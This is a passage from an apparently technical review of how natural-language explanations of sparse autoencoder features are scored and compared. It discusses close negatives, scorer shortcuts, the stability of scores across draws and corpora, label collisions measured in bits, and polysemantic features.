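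EleutherAI's Delphi software has a similar option, which uses a text encoder to convert active and inactive texts into vectors and then finds the inactive texts closest to the active ones. It can also show these to the explainer, which makes it less likely to write a description that fits them. But an encoder finds texts on similar topics, so it might return other sentences about quitting or refusing and miss "the bus stop". Close negatives can also come from texts that activate similar features, which test whether an explanation distinguishes the feature from similar ones.

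Comparing two explanations requires texts that fit one but not the other. A language model could write them, but EleutherAI warns that models aren't good at writing texts that almost contain a concept. Models may also miss part of a concept. A model asked for examples of "the word 'stop'" might write only sentences with "don't stop", which wouldn't distinguish any of the three explanations from the others.

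The overlap between two explanations on close negatives can differ from their overlap in ordinary text. Suppose that 10,000 of a million ordinary texts contain "stop", and that it follows "don't" or "won't" in 500 of them. The correct and broad explanations would then have an F1 of 0.10, far below the 0.67 in the small test. With other proportions, the small test could make the overlap look too low instead. Random texts are therefore better for measuring how often two explanations differ, though close negatives are good for finding out whether they differ at all.

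### Predicting well without reading the explanation

Comparing explanations by their predictions assumes that the predictions come from the explanations. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) tested how well simple rules can do using only clues in how the test was built, without the explanation or the text.

The clearest clue is in Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing tests, where inactive texts have more marked tokens than active texts. For features of GPT-2 small, the averages are 3.6 and 1.9. In active texts, the software marks only tokens whose activation is at least 30% of the text's maximum. In inactive texts, it marks random tokens, and their number is the average number of active tokens per active text, rounded up. That average includes tokens too weakly active to be marked in the active texts.

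Chen's rule returns "yes" whenever the number of marks differs from the number used for inactive texts. Over 1,001 tests of 500 features, it had a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the explanations. The rule requires the number of marks in inactive texts, which a scorer wouldn't know. But a similar rule that used only the unlabelled marks reached 0.902 on 500 other features, compared with 0.844 for the language models. On 27 tests of Gemma features, the comparison between this second rule and the language models was inconclusive.

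Predictions can also score well on simulation tests without using the explanation. Neuronpedia's stored examples are usually 17 tokens long and centred on the strongest activation, which falls on the ninth token in 91.3% of active examples. Predicting 1 for the middle token and 0 for the rest gives an average correlation of 0.732. In OpenAI's neuron data, texts differ in their average activation. Giving every token its text's true average scores 0.288, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations, although this prediction can't distinguish active tokens from inactive ones within a text.

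If a scorer relied on clues like these, it would make much the same predictions from any two explanations, so the explanations would appear to agree. The same can happen if it relies on the example texts alone. Chen trained a small model to predict activations in stored examples of some features and tested it on other features. The model scored 0.526 with explanations, and a version trained without them still scored 0.438.

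A simple control is to repeat the test with shuffled explanations, so that each feature is tested with another feature's explanation. If the score stays high, it isn't evidence about the explanation. Chen accepts a score as such evidence only if the real explanation beats the best rule that doesn't use explanations and the shuffled explanation fails to beat it.

Chen applied this control to 64-token excerpts cut at random positions, so that the strongest activation could be anywhere in the excerpt. The main scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. The correlation between its predictions and the actual activations, averaged over 49 features, was 0.331 with the real explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones. The correlations for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were 0.194 and 0.019, so both models' predictions depended on the explanations.

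The same control works for comparing two explanations. If predictions from two explanations of one feature correlate at 0.6, but predictions from explanations of different features correlate at 0.5 on the same texts, most of the apparent agreement comes from the scorer and the texts.

Chen also splits the correlation into two parts, one for predicting which texts have high activations and one for predicting which tokens do within each text:

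r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

Here r_w is the correlation after subtracting each text's average from its tokens, and r_b is the correlation between the texts' averages. η² is the share of the variation in true activations that lies between texts, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. Of Jev's 0.331, about 0.285 came from within texts. The formula holds for any two lists of numbers, so it could also show whether two explanations agree on the active tokens or only on the general kind of text.

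Scorers don't necessarily use the clue. Chen rebuilt the fuzzing tests so that active and inactive texts had the same pattern of marks, and the counting rule then did no better than chance. The score of Llama-3.1-70B, one of the original scorers, changed by only −0.001. The evidence is less reassuring for Gemini 2.0 Flash, the other scorer, which accepted active texts 24 percentage points less often when their middle token was unmarked, although such texts may be harder to judge.

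Chen therefore doesn't conclude that published rankings of features or dictionaries are wrong. In the only published comparison of two dictionaries that Chen could retest, the gap between their fuzzing scores was 0.03, and removing the clues changed it by 0.004. Jev's scores for the 49 features on Neuronpedia's stored examples had a rank correlation of 0.732 with its scores on the randomly cut excerpts. By a rule fixed in advance, this did not show that the position clue had distorted the ranking. But the rule wasn't sensitive. It detected no problem in any of 200 trials in which Chen added a position clue to half of the features in a similar set.

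## Why do explanations that read alike receive different scores?

An explanation's score depends on the scorer and the test texts as well as on the explanation, so two explanations that read alike can score differently when they are tested on different texts. The best evidence comes from van der Ben and colleagues, who changed one part of the pipeline at a time. When they reworded explanations and kept the test texts the same, simulation and detection scores changed little for most features. When they drew new example texts, one feature received five nearly identical explanations with simulation scores between −0.177 and 0.729.

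They rightly conclude that researchers can't detect unstable scores by checking whether the explanations are similar. But their published prompts and averages suggest that much of the instability came from how they built the simulation test, and some of the explanations they call similar may not be similar.

### What the study changed

The features come from two language models. Pythia-160M is a small research model, and its dictionary has 16,384 features. Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model, is about fifty times larger, and its dictionary has 65,536. The team took 10,000 texts of 32 tokens each and normally gave the explainer the ten that activated a feature most. Gemini Flash, a Google model, wrote most of the explanations and did all the scoring. Four experiments each changed one part of this routine:

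| Change | Versions | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 4 | the Pile (mixed text, also used to train the dictionaries), C4 (web text), Wikipedia, GitHub code |
| Draw | 5 | ten texts picked at random from the 100 that activate the feature most |
| Explainer | 2 | Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini |
| Paraphrase | 4 | the original explanation and three rewordings |

Each experiment covered between 159 and 267 features per model. A fifth experiment compared three types of sparse autoencoder.

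The paraphrase experiment is the easiest to interpret because only the wording changed. Gemini Flash reworded each explanation under instructions to keep exactly the same meaning, then scored all four versions on the same texts. Switching to a new corpus changes the examples, the explanation and the test texts together.

### Two measures of stability

The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how much of the variation in a set of scores comes from lasting differences between features:

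ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

The variance within features is how much one feature's score changes from version to version. The ICC is 1 if every feature keeps the same score across versions, and about 0 if a feature's scores differ from each other as much as they differ from other features' scores.

Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, call reliability poor when the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is below 0.5, moderate from 0.5 to 0.75, good from 0.75 to 0.9 and excellent above 0.9. They also warn that the ICC can be low because the things measured hardly differ from one another, even if the measurements agree.

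Top-k Jaccard lift measures whether the same features come out on top. If J is the Jaccard overlap between the k highest-scoring features in two versions of the pipeline, out of N features in total, then

lift = J / (k / (2N − k))

The fraction k / (2N − k) is roughly the Jaccard overlap of two random lists, so a lift of 1 means that the lists agree no more than chance. The scale is not intuitive. With 239 features, the number in the Pythia draw experiment, two top-ten lists give these values:

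| Features in common | Jaccard overlap | Lift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 8.3 |
| 9 | 0.82 | 38 |
| 10 | 1 | 47 |

### Similar explanations, unstable scores

The table sets the average similarity of a feature's explanations beside the ICC of each score.

| Change | Model | Cosine | BERTScore | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
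| Paraphrase | Pythia | 0.942 | 0.924 | 0.860 | 0.824 | 0.240 | 0.650 |
| Paraphrase | Apertus | 0.949 | 0.924 | 0.930 | 0.926 | 0.267 | 0.849 |
| Draw | Pythia | 0.892 | 0.874 | −0.021 | 0.178 | 0.349 | −0.010 |
| Draw | Apertus | 0.878 | 0.864 | −0.049 | 0.071 | 0.162 | −0.078 |
| Explainer | Pythia | 0.853 | 0.849 | 0.568 | 0.747 | 0.295 | 0.480 |
| Explainer | Apertus | 0.841 | 0.841 | 0.435 | 0.846 | 0.129 | 0.289 |
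| Corpus | Pythia | 0.840 | 0.844 | 0.028 | 0.151 | 0.076 | 0.122 |
| Corpus | Apertus | 0.824 | 0.832 | 0.155 | 0.414 | 0.018 | 0.110 |

The main evidence against using similarity as a diagnostic comes from comparing draws. Explanations from different draws are more alike than those from different explainers or corpora, yet their simulation and purity scores have the lowest ICCs in the table. Van der Ben and colleagues describe scores with negative ICCs as less consistent than chance.

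The paraphrase results are more encouraging. Rewording an explanation seldom changes its simulation or detection score much, so these scorers don't seem to react to particular words. Gemini Flash both wrote and scored the paraphrases, so it might have produced rewordings that it would score alike. The team therefore repeated the Pythia test with paraphrases by GPT-4o-mini. The ICC was 0.797 for simulation and 0.868 for detection, so the result doesn't depend on using the same model for both tasks. Purity, however, fell from 0.650 to 0.459.

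A high ICC across paraphrases doesn't mean that a feature would get a similar score on other texts. All four versions were scored on the same texts, so a feature with an easy set of texts got a high score four times. The ICC counts this luck as a difference between features.

Fuzzing has low ICCs even across paraphrases. Van der Ben and colleagues take this as a sign that it responds to surface wording, but the scores may instead be mostly noise. The average fuzzing scores in this experiment were between 0.51 and 0.57, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing, with standard deviations between 0.09 and 0.11. If each score rests on 20 items, as a detection score does, random answers would produce a standard deviation of about 0.11. Scoring the same wording several times would separate the two explanations, since an ICC that was still about 0.25 could not be due to paraphrasing.

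### Five explanations of feature 2208

Feature 2208 of the Pythia dictionary is the study's clearest example. All five draws led to explanations about algebra, and those from draws 0, 1 and 3 are identical as printed: "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions". The average cosine between the five explanations is 0.964 and the average BERTScore is 0.944.

| Draw | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
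|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.251 | 0.650 | 0.550 | 0.395 |
| 1 | 0.729 | 0.650 | 0.600 | 0.793 |
| 2 | 0.498 | 0.650 | 0.550 | 0.443 |
| 3 | −0.008 | 0.650 | 0.550 | 0.415 |
| 4 | −0.177 | 0.650 | 0.550 | 0.303 |

The explanations can't account for the 0.906 range in simulation scores, since the same printed phrase scored 0.251, 0.729 and −0.008. van der Ben and colleagues reach the same conclusion and suspect that the texts used for scoring caused the differences. This one feature shows that similar explanations don't guarantee similar scores.

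The constant detection score is weaker evidence of stability than it looks. The detection test has ten active and ten inactive texts and accepts only yes-or-no answers, so the score moves in steps of 0.05. A score of 0.650 means the scorer was right about 13 of the 20 texts, but it could have been a different 13 each time.

Coarse steps also help explain why detection has a low ICC across draws even though its scores hardly change. Within a draw, the standard deviation across features is only about 0.05, or one text in twenty. Koo and Li warn that ICC can be low because the items being scored differ little from one another, as these features do.

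### A shift shared by all features

The rest of this test of the study's conclusion uses the paper's published tables and prompts to draw inferences that van der Ben and colleagues don't draw.

The average simulation score of all features also changes from draw to draw, and it does so in the same way in both models:

| Draw | Pythia average | Apertus average | Feature 2208 | Feature 2208 minus Pythia average |
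|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.206 | 0.151 | 0.251 | 0.045 |
| 1 | 0.273 | 0.205 | 0.729 | 0.456 |
| 2 | 0.522 | 0.459 | 0.498 | −0.024 |
| 3 | 0.081 | 0.085 | −0.008 | −0.089 |
| 4 | −0.124 | −0.128 | −0.177 | −0.053 |

The two columns of averages have a correlation of 0.995. Independent random draws shouldn't produce this, because the two models have different dictionaries and features, and draw 4 for one feature should have nothing in common with draw 4 for another. With more than 150 features in each average, chance differences between draws would be around 0.02, not 0.6. The five draws also come in the same order in both models when sorted by average purity, which falls from 0.623 in draw 1 to 0.302 in draw 4 for Pythia and from 0.610 to 0.283 for Apertus.

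Something about each draw, most likely its set of scoring texts, therefore raised or lowered the scores of most features together. For example, if the software reused one random seed for every feature, draw 4 would take the same positions from every feature's ranked list of 100 texts. A selection that was unhelpful for one feature would then be unhelpful for most. The paper doesn't give enough detail to confirm this.

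Much of feature 2208's instability is part of this shared pattern. In every draw except draw 1, its score is within 0.09 of the average for all features. Subtracting each draw's average removes about 63% of the variance in the feature's five scores.

Shared shifts also distort the form of ICC that the study used for draws, called ICC(1,1). This form treats every change in a feature's score as random noise, even if all features change together. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, work out what it measures when shifts are present:

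ICC(1,1) ≈ (σ_r² − σ_c²/k) / (σ_r² + σ_c² + σ_v² − σ_c²/k)

Here σ_r² is the variance between the features' true scores, σ_c² is the variance of the shifts, σ_v² is the variance of the remaining noise, and k is now the number of draws. The shifts lower the numerator, and large enough shifts make the ICC negative. Suppose three features score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 in one draw and 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 in another. The features' order and the gaps between their scores are the same in both draws, but ICC(1,1) is −0.6.

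A negative value across draws therefore doesn't show that features swapped places more than chance would predict. Liljequist and colleagues advise against ICC(1,1) when shifts are present. They recommend two other forms: absolute agreement, which counts shifts as error, and consistency, which ignores them:

consistency = σ_r² / (σ_r² + σ_v²)

In the three-feature example, absolute agreement is 0.11 and consistency is 1.

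The published averages, standard deviations and ICCs allow a rough estimate of consistency in the real data. For simulation, the estimate is about 0.12 for Pythia and 0.04 for Apertus, which is no longer negative but still very poor. The shared shift explains the negative ICCs and the large swings in the averages, but removing it doesn't make individual features' scores repeatable.

### One prediction per text

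The remaining noise may come from the small amount of data behind each simulation score. The paper describes simulation as the usual token-level score, but under the prompt in its appendix, the scorer must "predict how strongly the feature would activate on each text" and return one number per text.

If the team used that prompt, each correlation compares two short lists of numbers, whose length the paper doesn't give. When the true correlation is zero, a correlation over n independent pairs has a standard deviation of about 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.33 for ten texts and 0.23 for twenty. After the shared shifts are removed, the noise in the simulation scores has an estimated standard deviation of 0.25 for Pythia and 0.28 for Apertus. One would expect noise of this size from correlations over ten to twenty texts, even with a perfectly consistent scorer.

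A token-level test on twenty texts would use 640 numbers instead of 20. The gain in precision could be large, though smaller than those counts imply because neighbouring tokens aren't independent. The results for draws are therefore weak evidence about simulation scores in studies that predict every token. Like detection, a text-level simulation score also can't show whether an explanation identifies the right tokens.

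The choice of texts could add to the problem. The average simulation score for Pythia features on the Pile was 0.705 in the corpus experiment but 0.19 over the five draws. Explanations based on a feature's top ten texts may be better than those based on a random ten of the top 100, but probably not by that much. A high correlation is easier to achieve when some texts activate the feature strongly and others don't activate it at all than when all of them activate it to a similar degree.

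Some features may also have had too few activating texts to draw from. In the corpus experiment, only 143 of 258 Pythia features had at least ten activating texts in the Pile sample. If the draw experiment used similar features, many of them can't have had a pool of 100 activating texts.

### Is 0.84 a high similarity?

The claim that explanations stay similar while scores change also depends on what counts as similar. van der Ben and colleagues only compare explanations of the same feature, so a reader can't tell how 0.84 compares with the similarity between explanations of different features. The study's encoder, E5-small-v2, gives cosine similarities of around 0.7 to 1.0, so 0.84 could be ordinary or even low.

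The BERTScores are more revealing. If they are raw F1 scores, rescaling them with the baseline of 0.831 for random web sentences gives:

| Change | Pythia | Apertus |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Draw | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Explainer | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Corpus | 0.08 | 0.01 |

By this measure, two explanations of the same Apertus feature, each from a different corpus, are hardly more alike than two random sentences from the web. Using unrelated explanations as the baseline instead would probably lower the scores further.

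The study's examples support this reading. The table gives slightly shortened explanations of two Apertus features in each corpus, with their simulation scores.

| Corpus | Feature 4081 | Score | Feature 63699 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pile | titles, headings or introductory sentences | 0.675 | headings, titles or introductory sections | 0.677 |
| C4 | the end of a phrase | 0.811 | physical properties of objects | 0.773 |
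| Wikipedia | passive voice constructions | 0.636 | attribution of statements or beliefs | 0.823 |
| Code | assembly language source code | 0.484 | assembly language code | 0.822 |

"Passive voice constructions" and "assembly language source code" have clearly different meanings. Yet the average cosine is 0.814 for feature 4081 and 0.836 for feature 63699, close to the 0.824 average for all Apertus features in the corpus experiment. An average cosine of 0.82 to 0.84 is therefore compatible with explanations that have nothing in common. The data don't show that similar explanations received different scores when the corpus changed, because the explanations may have changed too.

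The claim is better supported for draws, where the cosines average 0.88 to 0.89 and feature 2208 is an indisputable example. The paraphrase experiment kept the test texts the same, and the explainer experiment gave both explainers the same examples, so differences between explanations should matter more in these two experiments than in the other two. Paraphrases are more alike than explanations by two explainers, and their simulation, detection and purity scores are also more stable in both models. Similarity may therefore still help to predict whether scores will agree on a fixed set of texts, but two experiments can't establish this, and the explainer comparison has only two raters, while Koo and Li recommend at least three.

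A better test would compare individual pairs of explanations. For every feature, a researcher could calculate the similarity of two explanations and the difference between their scores on the same texts, then check whether similarity correlates with score difference. Van der Ben and colleagues instead compare averages for whole experiments and describe a few selected features, which can't show how useful similarity is for a typical pair.

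### Separate evidence for wording, scores and rankings

Explanations count as stable in wording only if their similarity is well above that of unrelated explanations. The study's paraphrases would almost certainly pass this test, and explanations from different draws probably would too. We can't tell for explanations from different explainers and corpora, because their published similarities are too close to the likely baseline for unrelated explanations.

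Stable wording doesn't guarantee stable scores, so a claim that scores are stable needs repeated scoring. The study supports the limited claim that simulation and detection give similar results for differently worded versions of one explanation on the same texts, but not the stronger claim that a feature would keep its score with new texts. A change of score doesn't always indicate a fault. Pythia's feature 7223 has explanations about bacteria and disease in three corpora and about computer viruses in GitHub code, and a feature like that could reasonably score differently in each.

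Averages can also agree while individual scores don't. For Pythia, the average simulation score was 0.740 with Gemini Flash as the explainer and 0.753 with GPT-4o-mini, but the ICC between the two sets of scores was only 0.568. Van der Ben and colleagues warn that stable averages hide this instability. Their warning applies to changes of explainer, but average simulation scores across draws range from −0.124 to 0.522, so those averages would have revealed the instability.

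Rankings need their own test because researchers often choose the best-scoring features for closer study. Across paraphrases of the Pythia explanations, the lift for the top ten was 42.9 for detection (equivalent to nine shared features), 28.2 for simulation (seven) and 9.3 for fuzzing (three). Across draws, the lift for simulation was 0.82 for Pythia and 0.97 for Apertus, so two top-ten lists had less than one feature in common on average. A shift that raises or lowers all scores equally can't change a ranking, so the shared shift isn't the only problem.

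A good ICC doesn't guarantee a stable ranking either. The two explainers' detection scores for Pythia had an ICC of 0.747, close to the threshold for good reliability, but a lift of only 2.56, meaning that about one feature in ten was shared. This may be partly because detection scores change in coarse steps, so many features can tie for the last places on the list.

van der Ben and colleagues propose a Stability Check for researchers who want to compare dictionaries by their scores. The researcher runs the evaluation several times and changes only one factor, preferably the draw. The scores pass if the ICC is at least 0.5 and the lift is at least 2. The ICC threshold is reasonable, though a researcher should report consistency as well as absolute agreement in case the scores shift together. The lift threshold is very low. With 239 features, two top-ten lists can pass with an average of 0.8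 features in common. Detection passes this part of the check for Pythia across draws, with a lift of 2.09, although its confidence interval extends down to 0. Reporting the number of shared features would make such a result easier to judge.

They also propose a Minimum Reporting Checklist that covers the corpus, the number of activating examples and how the researcher chose them, the number of draws, the explainer's name and version, and at least one measure of stability. It leaves out the scorer, the scoring prompt and the choice of scoring texts, which seem to matter a great deal in this study.

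The check is meant to keep researchers from mistaking an effect of the pipeline for a difference between dictionaries. In the study's breakdown of the variance in Pythia's simulation scores, the draw accounts for 50% (59% in the paper's text), the corpus for 38% and the type of autoencoder for 2%. It probably understates the role of the autoencoder. Average simulation scores range from 0.602 to 0.756 across the three types of autoencoder, about as widely as across the four corpora (0.567 to 0.705). The analysis can track how one feature's score changes between corpora but not between autoencoders, because features from one autoencoder have no counterparts in another's dictionary.

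Even scores that pass every stability test may not measure the quality of explanations. Chen points out that a clue present in every version of a test adds no variance, so an experiment that measures variance can't detect it. If a scorer relied on such a clue, its scores could be very stable without depending on the explanations. Van der Ben and colleagues likewise claim only to have tested whether scores are consistent, not whether they capture interpretability.

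## Can one explanation fit many features, and one feature many explanations?

In practice, explanations and components do not match one to one, which makes explanations harder to compare. In one collection, experts labelled 101 features "plural nouns", so features with the same explanation may still be different. A single feature can also have several explanations that differ in meaning but are each partly right.

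### One label for 101 features

*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) calls it a descriptive collision when several features have the same explanation. McCann counted collisions among 722 hand-labelled features from the language models Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M. The features have only 235 different labels, and 593 of the features (82.1%) share a label with at least one other. The most common label is "plural nouns", followed by "plural animate nouns", with 36 features, and "promotes singular verbs", with 25.

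This is an average of 3.07 features per label, which understates how much features share labels. More than half of the labels occur only once, but most features have a label that occurs more than once. If we average over features instead of labels, a feature's label occurs more than 21 times.

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) studied how groups of features produce a model's behaviour. They looked for features that help a model choose between singular and plural verbs, as in "The secretaries near the cars has/have". They measured a feature's influence by estimating how much the model's preference between the two verbs would change if the feature's activation were replaced with its activation from a matching sentence with a singular subject. They labelled features by what activates them or by what they cause, so the labels include both "plural nouns" and "promotes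 plural verbs".

This selection explains many of the collisions. Thirteen of the fifteen most common labels contain the word "singular" or "plural", and they cover 307 of the 722 features. Features in a random sample of the same size would probably share labels less often, but sharing could still be more common across a whole dictionary, because collisions become more likely as the number of features grows.

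### Resolution in bits

McCann measures how well a label identifies a feature in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the possibilities. Finding one feature among N takes log₂ N bits, or 9.50 bits for 722 features. Someone who reads a label that n features share still needs log₂ n bits to find the right one. Averaging over all features gives

remaining uncertainty = Σ (n/N) log₂ n

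resolution = log₂ N − remaining uncertainty

where the sum runs over the labels. For "plural nouns", log₂ 101 is 6.66 bits. Multiplying by its share of the features, 101/722, gives 0.93 bits. All the labels together give 2.85 bits, so this one label supplies about a third of the uncertainty. The resolution is 9.50 − 2.85 = 6.65 bits, or 70% of the maximum. On average, reading a label leaves as much uncertainty as a choice among about seven equally likely features.

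This result depends on when two labels count as the same. McCann requires identical wording, so "promotes plural verbs" and "predicts plural verbs" count as different labels. The table shows how merging some labels under a looser criterion affects the result. Each row after the first applies only the merger it lists.

| Labels treated as the same | Features covered | Remaining uncertainty | Resolution |
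|---|---|---|---|
| identical wording only | – | 2.85 bits | 6.65 bits |
| "promotes plural verbs", "predicts plural verbs", "promotes plural verb forms" | 41 | 2.94 bits | 6.56 bits |
| "plural nouns", "plural NPs" (noun phrases) | 120 | 2.95 bits | 6.55 bits |
| "plural nouns", "plural NPs", "plural animate nouns", "plural inanimate nouns", "plural subjects" | 193 | 3.36 bits | 6.14 bits |

Merging near-synonyms adds only about 0.1 bits of uncertainty. The last row, which a lenient judge might well accept, adds 0.5 bits, equivalent to choosing among ten features instead of seven. A stricter criterion would reduce the uncertainty. For example, seventy of the features have notes, and those for "plural nouns" include "algebra contexts", "scientific contexts" and "multiple languages". Treating these notes as part of the label would split the "plural nouns" group.

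The number of different labels also limits how precisely a label can identify a feature, because k labels can supply at most log₂ k bits. Identifying one feature in Templeton and colleagues' 34-million-feature dictionary takes about 25 bits. A million different labels, used equally often, would supply only about 20 bits, and 34 features would share each label.

### Shared labels across layers and models

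The collection covers two models and many layers. In McCann's table, the "plural nouns" features come from 18 combinations of layer and component type. Of the 106 labels that occur more than once, 60 occur in at least two layers. McCann points out that features in different layers can't be the same feature, because each dictionary belongs to one layer.

However, a researcher who looks up a feature already knows its model and layer. If the 101 features were spread evenly over the 18 sites, knowing the site would reduce the uncertainty from 6.66 bits to 2.49. Some repetition is also to be expected in a working model. If a model passes the information that a subject is plural through several layers, "plural nouns" may be a good label in each of them. McCann acknowledges that some features may be redundant in this way, and that harmless collisions still need to be separated from harmful ones.

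McCann expects machine-written labels to collide at least as often as the experts' labels but doesn't test this. A count of identical wordings could show the opposite, because explainers vary their wording even for the same feature. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) described each of a set of GPT-2 features five times, using different random samples of its activating examples. With one common prompt, 12.2% of the descriptions were identical, and with another, none were. If descriptions of the same feature rarely match, descriptions of different features will seldom match exactly, even when they mean the same thing.

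*SAEExplainer* avoids this problem by measuring how similar explanations are instead of whether their wording matches exactly. It selects features whose vectors are far apart and compares their explanations. The average similarity was 0.475 for Neuronpedia's explanations and 0.383 for *SAEExplainer*'s, which the paper takes as evidence that its explanations distinguish features better. This comparison is reasonable if both sets are accurate, but inaccurate explanations about random subjects would also have low similarity.

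### Can an explanation tell a feature from its neighbours?

Detection scoring tests whether an explanation predicts which texts activate a feature, but not whether the explanation fits other features equally well. "Plural nouns" could score 0.95 for each of 101 features. McCann proves a formal version of this point, that two features with the same explanation must get the same score if they are active on exactly the same test texts. The proof is correct, but the result is limited because no description of inputs could distinguish two such features on those texts.

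The more useful proposal is a discrimination score. For a feature f with explanation E, the researcher finds the k features whose active texts overlap most with f's. For each neighbour g, the researcher collects texts t⁺ that activate f but not g, and texts t⁻ that activate g but not f. A language model J reads each text with the explanation and estimates the probability that f is active. The score is

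S(f) = (1/k) Σ_g P( J(t⁺, E) > J(t⁻, E) )

The score is the share of pairs in which the explanation fits the right text better, averaged over the neighbours. Suppose f is active on plural nouns in algebra and g on plural nouns in recipes. "Plural nouns" fits both texts, so it should score about 0.5, which is chance. "Plural nouns in algebra" should score close to 1.

*DECODE* (2026) describes a real pair of features for which such a test would be useful. One is active on words that start with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state". The other is active only on "state". An expert found this arbitrary boundary only by reading the two features' examples side by side, because each explanation was faithful on its own. The explanation "words that start with 'sta'" would do well in an ordinary detection test but couldn't distinguish the first feature from the second.

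McCann hasn't tested the discrimination score on real features. If f and g are active on exactly the same texts, there is no t⁺ or t⁻, so the score is undefined. If g is active on only some of f's texts, there is no t⁻. These problems are most likely with the closest neighbours. The formula also gives no credit for ties, so a judge that answered only yes or no would give "plural nouns" a score near 0 in the algebra example instead of 0.5. Counting each tie as half would correct this. The score also takes many readings to compute. McCann suggests eight neighbours and four pairs for each, which means 64 readings per feature.

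McCann also proposes dividing the detection score by the number of features with the same explanation. If 101 features were labelled "plural nouns", a score of 0.95 would become 0.95/101, or about 0.009. This requires no new readings, but it penalises correct labels whenever a model has true duplicates. For example, Boggust and colleagues found two features in different layers of a Gemma model that are both active on the token "Advertisement", one described as "the word Advertisement" and the other as "advertisement markers".

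To reduce such variation, Boggust and colleagues replace free text with a small formal language. It has one symbol for an exact string, another for all forms of a word, and a third for a category such as colours. Both features then get the same description, [:symbol Advertisement:], which makes it easier to notice that they are redundant. McCann's adjustment would halve the score of each formal description but leave the scores of the two differently worded free-text descriptions unchanged, so it would reward an explainer for varying its wording.

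A better adjustment would first check whether the features are duplicates. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the usual check, computing the cosine between the features' directions. A high cosine suggests they are redundant. This check works within one dictionary but not between models, whose directions aren't comparable. Another check is to compare features with similar labels on the same inputs. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) did this for five features with coffee-related labels and found that the one labeled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" had very low activations on all the terms tested.

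Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, evaluated hundreds of sparse autoencoders and found that the features that contribute most to the total activation are less interpretable and more redundant than the rest. A collision rate that counts every feature equally could therefore understate how often a researcher encounters collisions when studying a model's behaviour.

### Several patterns in one feature

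A feature is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated patterns. Zhang and Wang give the hypothetical example of a feature that is active on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles. If one explainer sees only examples about Socrates and another sees only examples about Los Angeles, they will write completely different explanations, each right about part of the feature.

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that looks for such patterns deliberately. PRISM collects 1,000 texts spread evenly over the top 1% of a component's activations. A text encoder converts them into vectors, and the k-means algorithm groups the vectors into five clusters. A language model then describes each cluster based on the 20 texts in it that activate the component most strongly.

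PRISM measures how polysemantic the component is by averaging the cosine similarities of all pairs among the five descriptions. A low average means the component responds to diverse patterns. One GPT-2 XL neuron scored 0.38, and people who labelled the same clusters rated the coherence of their own labels at 0.40 out of 1. Seven people did this for eight components, and their ratings generally agreed well with PRISM's scores. Kopf and colleagues also found that randomly assigned descriptions were notably less similar than the real ones, so the encoder's high baseline similarity doesn't fully explain how similar the real descriptions are.

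To test whether the descriptions are correct, the team had a language model write ten texts to fit each one and compared them with 1,000 random texts. The score, AUROC, is the probability that a text written to fit the description activates the component more than a random text does, so chance is 0.5. The table compares PRISM with the best method that writes only one description per component.

| Components | Best single description | PRISM, average of five | PRISM, best of five |
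|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| GPT-2 small features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma features | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

Taking the best of five noisy scores raises the result. With ten texts per description, five useless descriptions of a neuron would have a best score of about 0.61 on average, assuming independent scores without ties. The neuron scores of 0.85 and 0.71 are clearly higher, so at least some of the descriptions are right. But the average scores are no better than a single description's, apart from a difference of 0.01 for GPT-2 XL. For the sparse-autoencoder features, there is little evidence that five descriptions are better than one.

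One likely reason is that k-means always returns five clusters, even if a component has only one pattern. Kopf and colleagues found that using more clusters made the best description better but the average one worse, because it split up coherent patterns. The encoder also groups texts largely by topic. If a feature is active on the word "not" in any context, its texts could form clusters about sport, law and cooking, and the five descriptions might look like five meanings.

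Golimblevskaia and colleagues instead propose clustering texts by what caused the activation. For each text, their method records which earlier features and attention heads contributed most, then groups texts that share many contributors. The number of clusters isn't fixed in advance. An explainer describes each cluster, then combines the descriptions into one.

A feature's apparent meanings sometimes share a word. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) tested whether features of GPT-2 distinguish the senses of ambiguous words and found that between 18% and 32% of active features in a layer did not. If a feature responds to both river banks and financial banks, one explainer might write "river banks" and another "financial banks". Those explanations have no items in common, but the best explanation is a third, "the word 'bank'", which covers both.

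### Different examples, different descriptions

A feature without unrelated meanings can still get different descriptions, depending on how strongly the examples activate it. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) generated images that activate a vision feature to increasing degrees. At lower activations, the images show green surfaces with line markings, as on a tennis court, often without a visible ball. At the highest activations, they consistently show a tennis ball, but the surroundings vary more. An explainer would probably write "tennis balls" if given only the strongest examples, but might write "tennis courts" if given the weaker ones.

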